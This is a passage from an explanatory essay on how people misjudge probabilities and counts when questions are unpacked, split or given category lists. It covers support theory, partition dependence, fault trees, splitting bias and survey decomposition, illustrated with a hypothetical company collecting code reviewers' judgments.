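Another experiment asked for a decision instead of a number, which makes it closer to a reviewer approving a code change. It gave 148 medical students the same case of a woman with lupus, an autoimmune disease, who had a fever and a headache. All the students read that many diagnoses were possible. Half were given sinusitis as the only example, and the rest were given sinusitis and four more serious conditions. Doctors do not normally order a brain scan for sinusitis. Of the students given only sinusitis, 20% recommended a scan, compared with 32% of those given all five conditions.

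Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007), in *Medicine in words and numbers*, later ran a similar comparison with 86 Dutch family doctors. Each of the three cases had a short or a long list of diagnoses, and the doctors answered on a scale with numbers, words or both. In all three cases and on every scale, doctors gave the diagnoses grouped as "other" in the short list a higher total probability when they saw the long list. Asking for frequencies seems to reduce this effect somewhat more than changing the scale, since Tversky and Koehler found less subadditivity in judgments of frequency than in judgments of probability.

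### Two alternatives, and more than two

To test whether people overrate whatever they are asked about, Redelmeier and colleagues gave the farmer's case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the probability that the farmer would survive the hospital stay, and half judged the probability that he would die during it. The average answers were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. If the students had overrated whichever outcome they were asked about, the total should have been more than 100%.

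This follows from the formula of support theory. With only two alternatives, both questions compare the same two descriptions, and

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)) + s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)) = 1.

With three or more alternatives, "anything else" covers a different set of rivals in each question. In the login example, reviewers give 0.42 to a fault in the new code, 0.42 to a fault elsewhere and 0.40 to a week without failure, for a total of 1.24 instead of 1. Brenner and Koehler (1999) note in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* that the excess typically disappears when people compare one named candidate with another, so grouping the rivals together seems to cause it. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly conclude that people overestimate a possibility because it is specified, not because it is the one being evaluated.

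With a single yes/no leaf question, half the reviewers could judge how likely the page is to fail and the other half how likely it is to keep working, and their answers should on average be consistent. But a decomposition seldom consists of one question. Suppose the page has crashed, and the company wants to know which of four components is to blame. If it asks a separate yes/no question about each component, reviewers compare that component with all other causes lumped together as "anything else" and judge its probability too high. The company may then receive two or three confident "yes" answers when only one can be right. The Tel Aviv physicians put the chance of living one to ten years at 55% and the chance of living longer at 69%. Because both are above one half, many physicians might have said yes to each if the researchers had demanded a yes or a no, even though the two outcomes exclude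 each other.

Koehler and colleagues measured how often people's probabilities for the parts of an event add up to more than 100%. They told 115 students and staff at Stanford which course somebody had taken, and asked how likely it was that this person's main subject was each of the only four possibilities, economics, political science, psychology and sociology. Each participant answered all the questions, but the questions were mixed up and used different first names, so it was not obvious that the answers should add up to 100%. Only seven of the 115 had totals of 100% or less.

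The total also depended on the evidence. It was higher for courses that fitted all four subjects well, such as statistics, than for courses that fitted none of them, such as modern physics. Koehler and colleagues call this the enhancement effect. In another of their experiments, people judged the guilt of five murder suspects, and evidence that made all the suspects look worse increased the total. According to their explanation, the stronger the case for the candidate in question, the less carefully people think through the others. In symbols, the support for "anything but A" is the sum of the supports of the other candidates multiplied by a weight

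w = 1 − b·s(A), with b > 0,

so that strong support for A shrinks the weight of all its rivals. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to fix the problem with more information. A reviewer who reads a long error log with something suspicious about every component may give every component a higher probability, when logically a rise for one should mean a fall for another.

People's probabilities for two exhaustive alternatives do not always total 100% either. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999) found totals below 100%, and Idson, Krantz and colleagues (2001), in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below it. Idson and colleagues revised the equation of support theory to allow for people treating the evidence for a statement differently from the evidence for its alternative, and the revised equation predicted people's answers better. If a reviewer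 mainly weighs the evidence for the statement they are asked about, two alternatives with little evidence will both get low probabilities. A yes/no leaf question about something obscure may then get a "no" whether the company asks about a statement or its opposite. It isn't clear how often this happens. According to *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, researchers have yet to establish how robust such violations are across different kinds of experiment.

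### When a list lowers the judgment

Support theory allows unpacking to raise a judgment or leave it alone, but never to lower it. This turned out to be wrong.

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, gave 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States questions about the likelihood of events. One question described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets, as opposed to loving all pets. This was the packed version, which named no particular pet. Other students judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", which names a pet a child might well hate. A third version named horses instead of tarantulas.

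The average judged probability for the packed questions was 56.2%. Naming typical cases such as tarantulas made almost no difference (57.3%), but naming atypical ones such as horses lowered the average to 44.6%. The drop was statistically significant across students and across questions, although only seven questions were usable. Two other groups studied the same cases in a word list just before judging the packed questions, and they averaged 55.1% and 55.0%. Atypical cases therefore lowered the average only when the question itself named them.

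Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that listing typical cases had no effect and listing atypical cases lowered judgments. They suggest that people who read "a disease" think of typical diseases, while people who read "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" think mostly about the three listed and overlook more common causes of death that would otherwise have come to mind. On this account, atypical cases replace the typical ones people would have considered, which lowers the judgment if the listed cases have weak support and raises it if they have strong support. Listing typical cases doesn't change the judgment because people were already thinking of them.

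Reviewers of the shop's page may therefore give a lower probability when asked "Could the page fail because of leap years, an expired certificate or anything else?" than when asked "Could the page fail?" Listing unusual faults to make reviewers more careful could make them less careful.

The effect of a list is harder to predict because it also depends on how similar the listed examples are to one another. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai tested this in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*. For instance, participants judged the probability that an Italian businessman would travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", or to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city". Across four experiments with 1,115 people, participants gave higher probabilities when the examples were more varied. In the pilot experiment, the probability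 for the packed question, which listed no examples, fell between the other two. Listing examples could therefore raise or lower the judged probability of the same event, depending on which three came before "some other".

Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found in six studies that listing an event's parts can make the event seem less likely by making its description more complicated to read, especially when people already know what the parts are. For example, people already know which numbers on a die are even, so listing 2, 4 and 6 doesn't remind them of outcomes they had overlooked.

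The original effect also looks less robust. Hadjichristidis et al. (2001) point out that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted three times that an unpacked description would get a higher probability than the packed one, but observed it only twice. In their own series of studies, Hadjichristidis et al. consistently failed to find the effect. Subadditivity in sums, where separate judgments of several parts add up to too much, is a different finding and is well replicated, whereas a longer description of one event gets a higher probability only for some lists.

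### Forgotten cases, samples and noise

The judged probabilities of an event's parts can add up to more than the judged probability of the whole. Support theory attributes this to possibilities that people overlook or give too little weight when they judge the whole. There is a simpler explanation in which nobody overlooks anything.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, assume that people estimate a probability by counting cases in memory, and that they misread each case with a small probability d. A person then counts some cases that don't belong and misses some that do. If the correct proportion is P, the average estimate is

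P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d − 2dP.

When an event is rare, many more cases could be wrongly counted as hits than there are real hits to miss, so the estimate is too high. With d = 0.05, an event with a probability of 10% is judged 14% likely on average. The average estimates for three such events that are mutually exclusive total 42%, while the event that at least one of them occurs, which has a true probability of 30%, is judged 32% likely. In general, the estimates for n parts sum to (n − 1)d more than the estimate for the whole. If the parts cover every possibility, their estimates sum to 1 + (n − 2)d, which is exactly 1 when there are two parts.

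Random errors in reading from memory bias the answers systematically, because they push every estimate towards the middle of the scale. Averaging over more reviewers won't remove this bias.

Another family of explanations starts from mental sampling. People think of a few examples, count how many fit, and then moderate the result because the sample is small. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, the sum of n parts exceeds the whole by

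(n − 1) × a / (N + 2a),

where N is the number of examples and a sets how strongly people pull their answers towards the middle. This is the formula of Costello and Watts with a different expression in place of d. It predicts that people who consider more examples will be less subadditive. It also connects the effect to ease of recall. *The Bayesian Sampler* cites an experiment in which people estimated how many words in four pages of a novel were seven letters long and ended in "ing", or had "n" as the sixth of seven letters. They gave a higher number for the "ing" words, although every such word also has "n" in sixth place, because "ing" is a better cue for thinking of examples.

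The explanations make different predictions, and the experiments favour different ones.

Overlooked cases do not seem to be the whole explanation for subadditivity, because it also occurs when there are no cases to forget. In the experiment behind *Dissecting Bayes*, people judged the probability of regions in a visual display and gave the two halves of a region a higher total than the whole region. A constant excess fitted the averages more than a thousand times better than exact addition, as the noise and sampling formulas predict for two parts, though not every participant showed it. *Deep distortions in faces and places* also reports subadditive judgments about which of three candidates, such as Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Adams, is shown in a picture.

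Noise explains much less of the Tel Aviv result. According to the formula, no average estimate can be lower than d, and the estimates for four exhaustive outcomes should total 1 + 2d. The physicians' lowest average was 14%, so d can be at most 0.14 and the total at most 128%, but the actual total was 164%. Only about 13 physicians judged each outcome, so the 14% is rough, but even the lower end of the confidence interval for the total is 134%. The sampling formula gives the same limit if people consider the same number of examples for each outcome. Something else must have added to the total, and discounting of the unnamed outcomes is the obvious candidate.

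Noise also doesn't explain why naming horses should lower a judgment by almost twelve points, because in the model of Costello and Watts the estimate depends on the event and the misreading rate, not the wording. Sampling explains the drop better, since words affect which examples come to mind. But the students who had just studied the word list also had horses in mind, and it made no difference to their answers. The narrow reading that Sloman and colleagues propose fits both results best.

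These results seem to have several causes, and a table shows more clearly which cause accounts for which result.

| Explanation | Parts judged separately total too much | Two exhaustive alternatives total 100% | Naming atypical cases lowers the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked or underweighted cases | Yes | Yes, built into the equation | No |
| Noise in memory | Yes, by (n − 1)d | Yes, follows from the noise | No |
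| Small mental samples | Yes, less with more samples | Yes | Possible, if words steer the samples |
| Narrow reading of descriptions | No prediction | No prediction | Yes |

### Listing cases and adding conditions

Unpacking is easy to confuse with the conjunction fallacy, a well-known error in probability judgment. After reading a description of a woman named Linda that fits the stereotype of a feminist, people judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

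In both cases, people judge the longer description more probable. But "and" adds a condition, so fewer possibilities fit, while a complete list joined by "or" describes the same event. It is therefore a mistake to rate "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller", whatever the truth about Linda. Someone who gives 60% to "the page fails" and 69% to the unpacked version is inconsistent, but the 69% may be correct.

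A leaf question meant to unpack the original question can narrow it instead. "Could customer text reach the database through the search box, the login form or any other route?" unpacks the original question. "Could customer text reach the database because the new code removed a filter?" is narrower, so its probability should be lower. A reviewer may still rate it as more likely because the removed filter offers a plausible explanation.

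Costello and Watts attribute both errors to noise. As evidence, they combine four judgments, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which should equal zero. In their model, the noise in the two added judgments cancels the noise in the two subtracted ones, and in their experiments the average was close to zero. Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy probability judgment, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality*, accept some of Costello and Watts's points but argue that newer experiments on the conjunction fallacy contradict the model.

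### When the unpacked answer is more accurate

An estimate that rises after unpacking may become more accurate. Roughly nine in ten American deaths have natural causes, so the packed estimate of 58% was much too low, and the 73% that people reached by judging the parts was closer. For the farmer with the heart attack, judging each outcome separately made the estimates less accurate, because all four groups of physicians gave higher figures than those in the medical literature.

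Whether listing the parts of an event improves a probability estimate depends on which way the packed answer is wrong. If people underestimate an event because they overlook likely ways for it to happen, as with the hung jury, a list that supplies those ways should help. If they already have the main cases in mind, the list won't help, and it may distract them from those cases if it includes only unusual ones. So a company that wants a better estimate of whether the login page will fail should list common faults that its reviewers tend to forget. It can identify those faults only from records of past failures.

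Adding up separate judgments is riskier than putting a list in one question. Suppose that noise of the kind Costello and Watts describe is the only error. The whole is then off by d(1 − 2P) on average, and the sum of n parts by d(n − 2P). With two parts, the sum is the more accurate of the two only when the event is more than 75% likely. With three or more parts it never is. The serious faults a company asks about are mostly unlikely, so the direct question would win. (The natural-death estimates show the limits of this calculation, since three parts did better there. People had false beliefs about how Americans die, and noise was the smaller problem.)

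Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, instead of comparing one specific possibility with everything else. They suggest that doctors unpack the alternatives to the diagnosis they have in mind to counter overconfidence. For the crashed login page, the same reviewer would see all four components and "something else", and give probabilities that add up to 100%. The individual figures would still depend on which options the list contains, as the actress's case shows.

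Totals can also reveal errors when nobody knows the right answer. If the probabilities given to four mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 164%, together they are at least 64 points too high. But a correct total is weak evidence that the individual estimates are accurate. The Toronto students' two answers added up to 99%, yet one of them was a 21% chance that the farmer would die in hospital. The physicians in Tel Aviv, whose answers added up to 164%, had put that chance at 14%, which was already too high.

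## How the choice of categories shifts judgments

People who divide 100% among listed options tend to start with equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. This is called partition dependence, where a partition is a set of categories that covers every possibility without overlap. Unpacking works mainly by bringing neglected cases to mind, but partition dependence occurs even when nobody has forgotten any cases.

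The mathematician Jean d'Alembert argued that the chance of at least one head in two coin tosses is 2/3, an error that Ahn and Ergin (2007) recount in *Framing Contingencies*. He divided the outcomes into three categories, with the first head coming on the first toss, on the second toss or not at all, and gave each a probability of 1/3. But the first category covers two of the four equally likely sequences and the second covers one, so the correct answer is 3/4.

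Wording alone can suggest a partition. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked some people how likely Sunday was to be hotter than any other day next week, which suggests two possibilities (Sunday is hotter or it isn't). They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Both questions concern the same event, but answers to the first leaned towards 1/2 and answers to the second towards 1/7. Ahn and Ergin point out that people are unlikely to have given different answers because they forgot the other days of the week.

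*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* repeated the test with 603 Americans. Half saw wordings that suggest two possibilities, so splitting the probability equally gives each 50%. The others saw wordings that suggest more than two possibilities.

| Event | Median answer, two possibilities | Median answer, larger set | Equal share in the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day next week | 24% | 15% | 14% |
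| Michigan wins the scoring title in a seven-team lacrosse league | 20% | 15% | 14% |
| IBM's shares rise more than those of 29 other companies | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| The hottest day next week is a weekday | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| An applicant, K.T., gets a job offer | 70% | 50% | 10% |

All the medians differ in the expected direction, though the IBM difference was not statistically significant. In the weekday question, the larger set has the higher equal share, and people's answers rose. This counts against the explanation that wordings suggesting a larger set simply make people more cautious, which would lower every answer. The K.T. question is the most worrying for anyone who collects ground truth. Participants knew that the company would make offers to 10 of its 100 applicants, and their only other information was an excerpt from a recommendation letter that called K.T. cheerful, bright and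 hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. Their median answer was still 50% with one wording and 70% with the other.

The effect on decisions is less certain. Fox and Rottenstreich also offered people a choice between $10 for certain and $50 if one company's shares rose more than those of any other company in the same index of 30. With the wording that suggests two possibilities, 23% took the gamble, compared with 11% with the wording that suggests thirty. In the replication, where the money was imaginary, the figures were 21% and 24%, and the difference was not significant. Leaf questions that ask for a decision rather than a number may therefore be less affected by the choice of categories.

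### A car that will not start

Research on category lists began with a study of car trouble. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) examined how people read a fault tree, a diagram that sorts everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. The tree in the study showed why a car might fail to start. The version for experienced garage mechanics had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged under each branch.

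Other mechanics saw the tree with three branches missing. Every case from those branches now belonged under "all other problems", the residual category, but that category grew only half as much as it should have. If the first group had put 40 cars under those three branches, the second group would have added about 20 to "all other problems" and spread the other 20 over the remaining branches. College students moved even less to the residual category than the mechanics did.

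A company that gives its reviewers a list of likely faults ending in "anything else" should therefore expect them to underuse that option, even if they know the software well. The experiment shows that people hardly noticed what was missing from the short list. It does not show whether the short list or the full one gave more accurate estimates, because checking that would require repair records.

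Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the fault tree had only small effects. Splitting one branch into two had a larger effect, making people consider that kind of fault more important.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) compared three explanations for why people moved so few cases to "all other problems". People may not think of the missing causes (availability). They may be unsure where a cause belongs (ambiguity); a corroded battery cable, for example, could count as a battery fault or a starting system fault. Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow had people generate causes in one task and sort them into categories in another, and they varied how credible the tree's cover story was. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made the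 shortfall worse wherever the designers could not remove it. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, although people had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like.

Availability cannot fully explain partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, asked business students at Duke University how likely various salary ranges were for recent graduates of their own programme and of Harvard Law School. Although people cannot forget a salary range, the students' answers about Harvard depended heavily on how finely the researchers had divided the ranges. Their answers about Duke depended on this much less. Fox and Clemen conclude that availability, ambiguity and guesses about what the questioner wants do not fully account for the bias.

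Their last study tested leading decision analysts, who help organisations put probabilities on uncertain events. The choice of categories shifted these experts' judgments too. The Duke students had the advantage of knowing something about the salaries in question, while the analysts' expertise was in how to ask people for probabilities.

See, Fox and Rottenstreich (2006) controlled what participants knew by showing them coloured shapes that appeared with different frequencies. Participants then judged how likely each kind of shape was. Their answers fell between the frequencies they had seen and an equal probability for each kind, and participants who were more confident about what they had learned stayed closer to the frequencies.

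### The equal share as a formula

If a person's belief in category i is pᵢ, and the list has n categories, then a simple model of the answer is

λpᵢ + (1 − λ)/n,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the person's own belief and 1 − λ is the weight on the equal split. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, propose a model of this form and support it with experiments.

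Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that the new code crashed the login page, and λ is 0.7. If the list has two options, "the new code" and "anything else", the reviewer answers 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50%, or 57%. With five options, the answer depends on whether the list subdivides "the new code" or "anything else".

| Options on the list | Equal share for the new code | Judged probability of the new code |
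|---|---|---|
| The new code; anything else | 50% | 57% |
| The new code; four other causes | 20% | 48% |
| Four kinds of fault in the new code; anything else | 80% | 66% |

The reviewer's belief is the same in every row, but whoever writes the list of categories can move the answer from just under one half to about two thirds, perhaps without realising it.

Estimates for rare causes shift more. If the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the database is to blame, they answer 22% when the only alternative is "anything else" and 13% when there are five options. A yes/no leaf question has two options, so it exaggerates the probability of unlikely faults more than a longer list does.

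With two options, this is the noise formula of Costello and Watts again, with λ equal to 1 − 2d. Answers to yes/no questions therefore cannot show whether people are misreading their memories or starting from an equal split. The difference appears with longer lists, because the equal share shrinks as options are added, whereas noise in memory alone gives no reason for the answer to change. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* covers both situations if people moderate a sample of N examples as if they had also seen a examples of every category. The weight on their own belief is then

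λ = N/(N + na).

With ten examples and a = 1, λ is 0.83 for a list of two categories and 0.67 for a list of five. People who know more can draw on more examples, so they should lean less on the equal split, as the Duke students did.

The replication gives a rough estimate of the weight on the equal split. For the Sunday question, the two groups' average answers were 31.9% and 26.7%, a gap of 5.2 points, and the equal shares that the wordings suggested were 35.7 points apart. Dividing the first gap by the second gives a weight of about 15%. The same calculation gives 4% for the IBM question, 8% for lacrosse, 31% for K.T. and 47% for the weekday question. Some participants probably ignored the partition that their wording suggested, in which case these figures are too low for the rest. Either way, no single value of λ fits every question, so a company cannot take the weight from a paper and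 use it to subtract the bias.

The formula also helps explain the mechanics' answers. Suppose they gave 40 cars to the three missing branches and 6 to "all other problems" when they saw the full tree. With λ at 0.7, starting from an equal split would lead them to add about 30 cars to "all other problems" on the short tree instead of 40. They added only about half of what they should have, which here would be 20. On these assumptions, the equal split explains part of the shortfall, and forgotten causes are a good candidate for the rest.

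### Importance weights and scoring lists

People divide importance among criteria much as they divide probability among causes. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) found that people give an attribute more total weight when a list splits it into sub-attributes than when it appears whole, an effect called the splitting bias.

Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* that the way options are grouped also affects how people divide money among beneficiaries and how they choose from a menu. In one experiment, people picked sweets from three bowls and tended to spread their choices across the bowls as well as across the kinds of sweet. A later replication by Li and Feldman succeeded, but Reichelson and colleagues found no effect of the bowls on children or adults. According to *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under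 uncertainty*, Feng and colleagues grouped job applicants by gender, nationality or university. They found that people, including experienced human resources professionals, chose applicants who varied more on whichever criterion defined the groups.

Suppose the company scores code changes on security and readability, and its managers believe that security should count for 60%. The scoring list has one item for security ("customer text cannot reach the database unchecked") and four for readability (clear names, useful comments, short functions and consistent formatting). Readability has four items because it is easier to break into small, checkable things, not because anyone decided it should have that many.

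Consider two changes. One is secure but fails every readability item, and the other is beautifully written and insecure.

| How the company sets the weights | Secure but messy | Neat but insecure |
|---|---|---|
| As the managers intend | 60% | 40% |
| Reviewers weight the five items, with λ = 0.7 | 48% | 52% |
| Every item counts the same | 20% | 80% |

If the reviewers set the weights themselves, the splitting bias is just enough to put the insecure change ahead. Weighting every item equally is much worse, although it looks neutral. This is the same formula with λ = 0, so each concern's weight depends only on how many items it has. Both errors are systematic, so adding reviewers would not help.

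The error is smaller if people weight security and readability before anyone splits them into items. With only two categories to weight, the formula gives security 57%, close to the intended 60%. The company can then divide the remaining 43% among the four readability items without changing the weight on security.

### Which remedies work

Knowledge of the subject has the best record of reducing this bias. The mechanics did better than the students, and the Duke students did better on Duke salaries than on Harvard ones. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject of a fault tree were more accurate and less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches. Fox, Ratner and Lieb found weaker partition dependence among people with relevant experience and among people with stronger preferences. So choosing reviewers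 who know the software should reduce the bias but won't remove it.

Warnings seem less likely to help much. The evidence is indirect, but if experts in decision analysis are susceptible to this effect, a warning at the top of a form is unlikely to protect an ordinary reviewer. Telling people the relevant base rate did not stop them from giving K.T. a 50% or 70% chance of an offer.

Letting people express doubt by giving a range does not eliminate the bias either. A reviewer who has no idea could in principle answer "between 5% and 60%" instead of committing to an equal share. But *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people without special knowledge gave a lower and an upper probability, and both still depended on the partition. Economists have also found the bias in prediction markets, where informed traders bet on basketball playoffs, the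 football World Cup and economic statistics, so money and competition are not enough to eliminate it.

Another option is to average the answers from several lists. In the example of the crashed page, the new code got 48% with one list of five and 66% with the other. The average is 57%, which is closer to the reviewer's belief of 60% than either answer. This is arithmetic, not an experimental result, and averaging works only if the lists' errors go in opposite directions. Averaging two lists that both split up the new code would leave most of the error.

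The detailed and short lists of categories should probably go to different people. In Ahn and Ergin's model, people can't forget a category once they have seen it, so someone who has read two lists judges as if they had read a single list with all the distinctions in both. A reviewer who answers the detailed version first may then answer the short version as if it were the detailed one.

Clemen and Ulu suggest correcting the answers afterwards, using a property they call interior additivity. The idea is that the equal share is the same in any two answers to yes/no questions, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other. The reviewer who believes in the new code at 60% and the database at 10% would answer as follows:

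- The new code caused the crash: 57%
- The database caused the crash: 22%
- One or the other caused the crash: 64%

Subtracting the database answer from the combined answer leaves 42 points for the new code, and subtracting the new code's answer leaves 7 for the database. This six-to-one ratio matches the reviewer's beliefs, whereas the direct answers of 57% and 22% make the new code look less than three times as likely as the database. After repeating the subtraction for every cause, the company can rescale the results to total 100%.

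The calculation assumes that reviewers treat "one or the other" as a single option out of two. If they see two named causes and a remainder, the equal share for the combined question is 2/3 and no longer cancels. Subtraction also increases random error because the difference between two independent answers has twice the variance of a single answer. A company with many reviewers might accept that, since it can average the random error away. Clemen and Ulu describe their own evidence that the method works as preliminary.

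## Survey evidence on counts and yes/no items

Surveys often ask people how many times they did something, or which of several things have happened to them. Questionnaire designers have long split such questions into parts, for example by asking separately about fast-food, Italian and Chinese restaurants instead of about eating out in general. The answers to the parts reliably add up to more than the answer to the single question. Many survey researchers welcomed the higher totals because they assumed that people mostly forget things, so a higher number is closer to the truth.

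Surveys are a strong test of decomposition because some answers can be checked against phone bills or court records. Unlike questions about general facts, such as how much tobacco America grows, these questions ask people about their own behaviour. If splitting such a question makes their answers less accurate, the explanation can't be that they never had the information.

### Phone calls and phone bills

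Belli, Schwarz and colleagues (2000), in *Decomposition Can Harm the Accuracy of Behavioural Frequency Reports*, asked employees of the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center how many phone calls they had made from work. The 87 people who answered were randomly assigned one of five questionnaires. Some questionnaires asked for a single total, either for one week or for the last six months of 1995. Others asked for the total in parts, such as calls in each month or calls to particular cities. The researchers then compared the answers with the employer's billing data.

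Weekly local calls could not be checked because the billing data had no figures for them. The database was also missing 18 people's phone numbers, which left between 11 and 15 people in each group.

| Calls and period | How the question was split | People checked | Average reported | Average in the records | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, six months | Not split | 15 | 69.5 | 87.7 | −20.8% |
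| Local, six months | By month | 13 | 208.9 | 72.3 | +188.9% |
| Long-distance, six months | Not split | 15 | 72.3 | 82.1 | −11.9% |
| Long-distance, six months | By month | 13 | 67.9 | 37.4 | +81.6% |
| Long-distance, six months | By city and region | 15 | 183.7 | 85.1 | +115.9% |
| Long-distance, one week | Not split | 14 | 8.7 | 3.7 | +135.1% |
| Long-distance, one week | By morning and afternoon of each day | 11 | 9.8 | 2.4 | +308.3% |

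Splitting the question raised the answers relative to the records in all four comparisons. The result for local calls is the most convincing. People who gave one total reported 20.8% too few calls, while people who answered month by month reported 188.9% too many. The average absolute error more than tripled, from 47.8 calls to 154.3.

The other comparisons are weaker. The difference for cities was significant only on a one-sided test, and the remaining two were not significant. In one of these, long-distance calls by month, the 13 people who answered in parts reported slightly fewer calls than the people who gave one total. They count as overreporting only because they happened to have made less than half as many calls as the other group.

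Belli and colleagues therefore rely partly on the consistency of the pattern, and put the probability that all four comparisons would show more overreporting by chance at 6%. The probability that all four would point in the same direction, either way, is 12.5%, and two of the comparisons share a control group, so they are not independent. The answers also varied enormously from person to person, so a few very high guesses could have moved an average a long way. The experiment is good evidence that splitting can turn a modest underestimate into a large overestimate, but it is a poor guide to the size of the overestimate elsewhere.

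Even without splitting, a shorter period produced a higher rate. People who gave a single total for one week reported 7.4 long-distance calls, which would come to about 192 in six months, while those who gave a single total for six months reported 61.7.

### Counting occasions or estimating a rate

In an experiment by Menon (1997), described by Belli and colleagues, people kept a week-long diary of three regular behaviours, such as washing their hair, and three irregular ones, such as drinking from a water fountain. They then reported how often they had done each, in answer to either a single question or several narrower ones. Judged against the diaries, splitting the question made reports of irregular behaviours more accurate and reduced overreporting, the opposite of what happened with the phone calls. It didn't help for regular behaviours.

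The two studies are consistent because people arrive at counts in different ways. Someone who washes their hair every other day can calculate a total from that rate, and trying to recall each wash adds nothing because the washes are so similar. Hardly anyone knows how often they drink from a fountain, so it is better to recall the occasions and count them. A narrow question can help by reminding people of a situation in which they might have drunk from one.

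Splitting a question seems to help when it gets people to count occasions they can remember. Six months of phone calls are too many and too similar to remember individually, so people guess a number for each month, and the errors add up. A reviewer at the online shop could probably count how many changes to the login page they rejected last week, but would guess if asked how many comments they left on other people's code in each month since January.

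Splitting the question did not help with long-distance calls over one week either, although a week should have been short enough for people to count their calls. Belli and colleagues attribute this to the cues. Earlier research had shown that people remember events poorly by date and better by place, by who was involved or by what happened. They expected splitting by city to work better, but it produced the largest overestimates of long-distance calls over six months. One explanation they offer is that a city's name easily brings a few calls to mind, and people infer that there must have been many more. A good cue could therefore make estimates less accurate if it helps people remember some occasions but not enough to count them all.

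Menon's result may not hold for behaviour that people don't record. The participants had written down every drink from a fountain, which may have made those drinks easier to remember.

*Using Decomposition as a Questioning Strategy* (Dykema and Schaeffer, 2006) uses court records of child support payments and three telephone surveys of the parents. The first survey asked whether any payments had been missed and then for the year's total. If a parent said that none had been missed, the researchers entered the amount owed as the total. The second survey asked about the amount received in each month. The third followed each family's payment schedule and asked how many of the weekly or monthly payments arrived, whether each was for the full amount and, if not, how much it was.

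Across all parents, the third survey did best on most measures of error, and Dykema and Schaeffer conclude that splitting works when the parts match the structure of what people are trying to remember. However, the surveys were not a randomised experiment, and the differences in the summary were not statistically significant. Part of the gain also came from parents who had received nothing, after the third survey asked whether they had received "even one" payment. For parents with ten to twelve payments in the year, the first survey did best on four of five measures. This fits Menon's result, since a parent who gets the same sum every month only needs to know the rate.

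### Why the parts add up to too much

Fiedler and Armbruster (1994) showed people a series of squares, triangles and other shapes. People reported more triangles in total when they estimated the upward-pointing and downward-pointing ones separately than when they estimated all triangles together. The explanation, which Belli and colleagues call the category-split model, is that people lose information about how often each thing occurred and their estimates drift towards the average for all the categories. If category i occurred fᵢ times and n categories together occurred T times, a simple version of the estimate is

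λfᵢ + (1 − λ)T/n,

where λ is the share of the information that survives. This is the equal-share formula for category lists with counts in place of probabilities, and like subadditive probabilities it makes small parts look too big.

In *Judging a Group by Sampling Members*, Hofmann and Windschitl (2008) tested this with students who read the opinions of 27 members of an imaginary committee, one at a time. Fifteen members supported a proposal and twelve opposed it. Half the students read that all twelve opponents belonged to the same church, while the other half read that the opponents were split five, four and three among three churches.

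Under the formula, students who remembered nothing about the numbers would divide the 27 people equally among the groups. With two groups, the opponents would get 13.5 members. With four groups, each would get 6.75, so the three groups of opponents would get 20.25 in total. The actual students remembered a good deal, so their answers should fall between these figures and the true number.

In the first experiment, students who saw the twelve opponents in three groups recalled an average of 16.1 in total. Students who saw them in one group recalled 11.6, which was not significantly different from the true figure. If λ is 0.5, the formula gives 5.9, 5.4 and 4.9 for the three groups, and the students' averages were 5.9, 5.4 and 4.7. The formula was less accurate for the fifteen supporters, giving 10.9 when the students recalled 12.1. The students who saw three groups therefore remembered more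 opponents than supporters, although there were fewer opponents. They also judged the committee's overall opinion to be closer to the opponents' view. In a second experiment, this effect was about the same size whether students estimated the numbers before or after judging the committee's opinion.

A single question about phone calls has no other categories whose average could pull the answer. Belli and colleagues use a looser version of the idea, in which people overestimate small counts and underestimate large ones. Suppose a reviewer approved eight changes a month for six months, or 48 in total, and every answer falls halfway between the true count and 20, whatever period the question covers. The reviewer would answer 34 when asked once about all six months, but 14 when asked about each month, which adds up to 84.

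More generally, if m is the number that answers drift towards, splitting the question into k parts gives a total error of

(1 − λ)(km − T).

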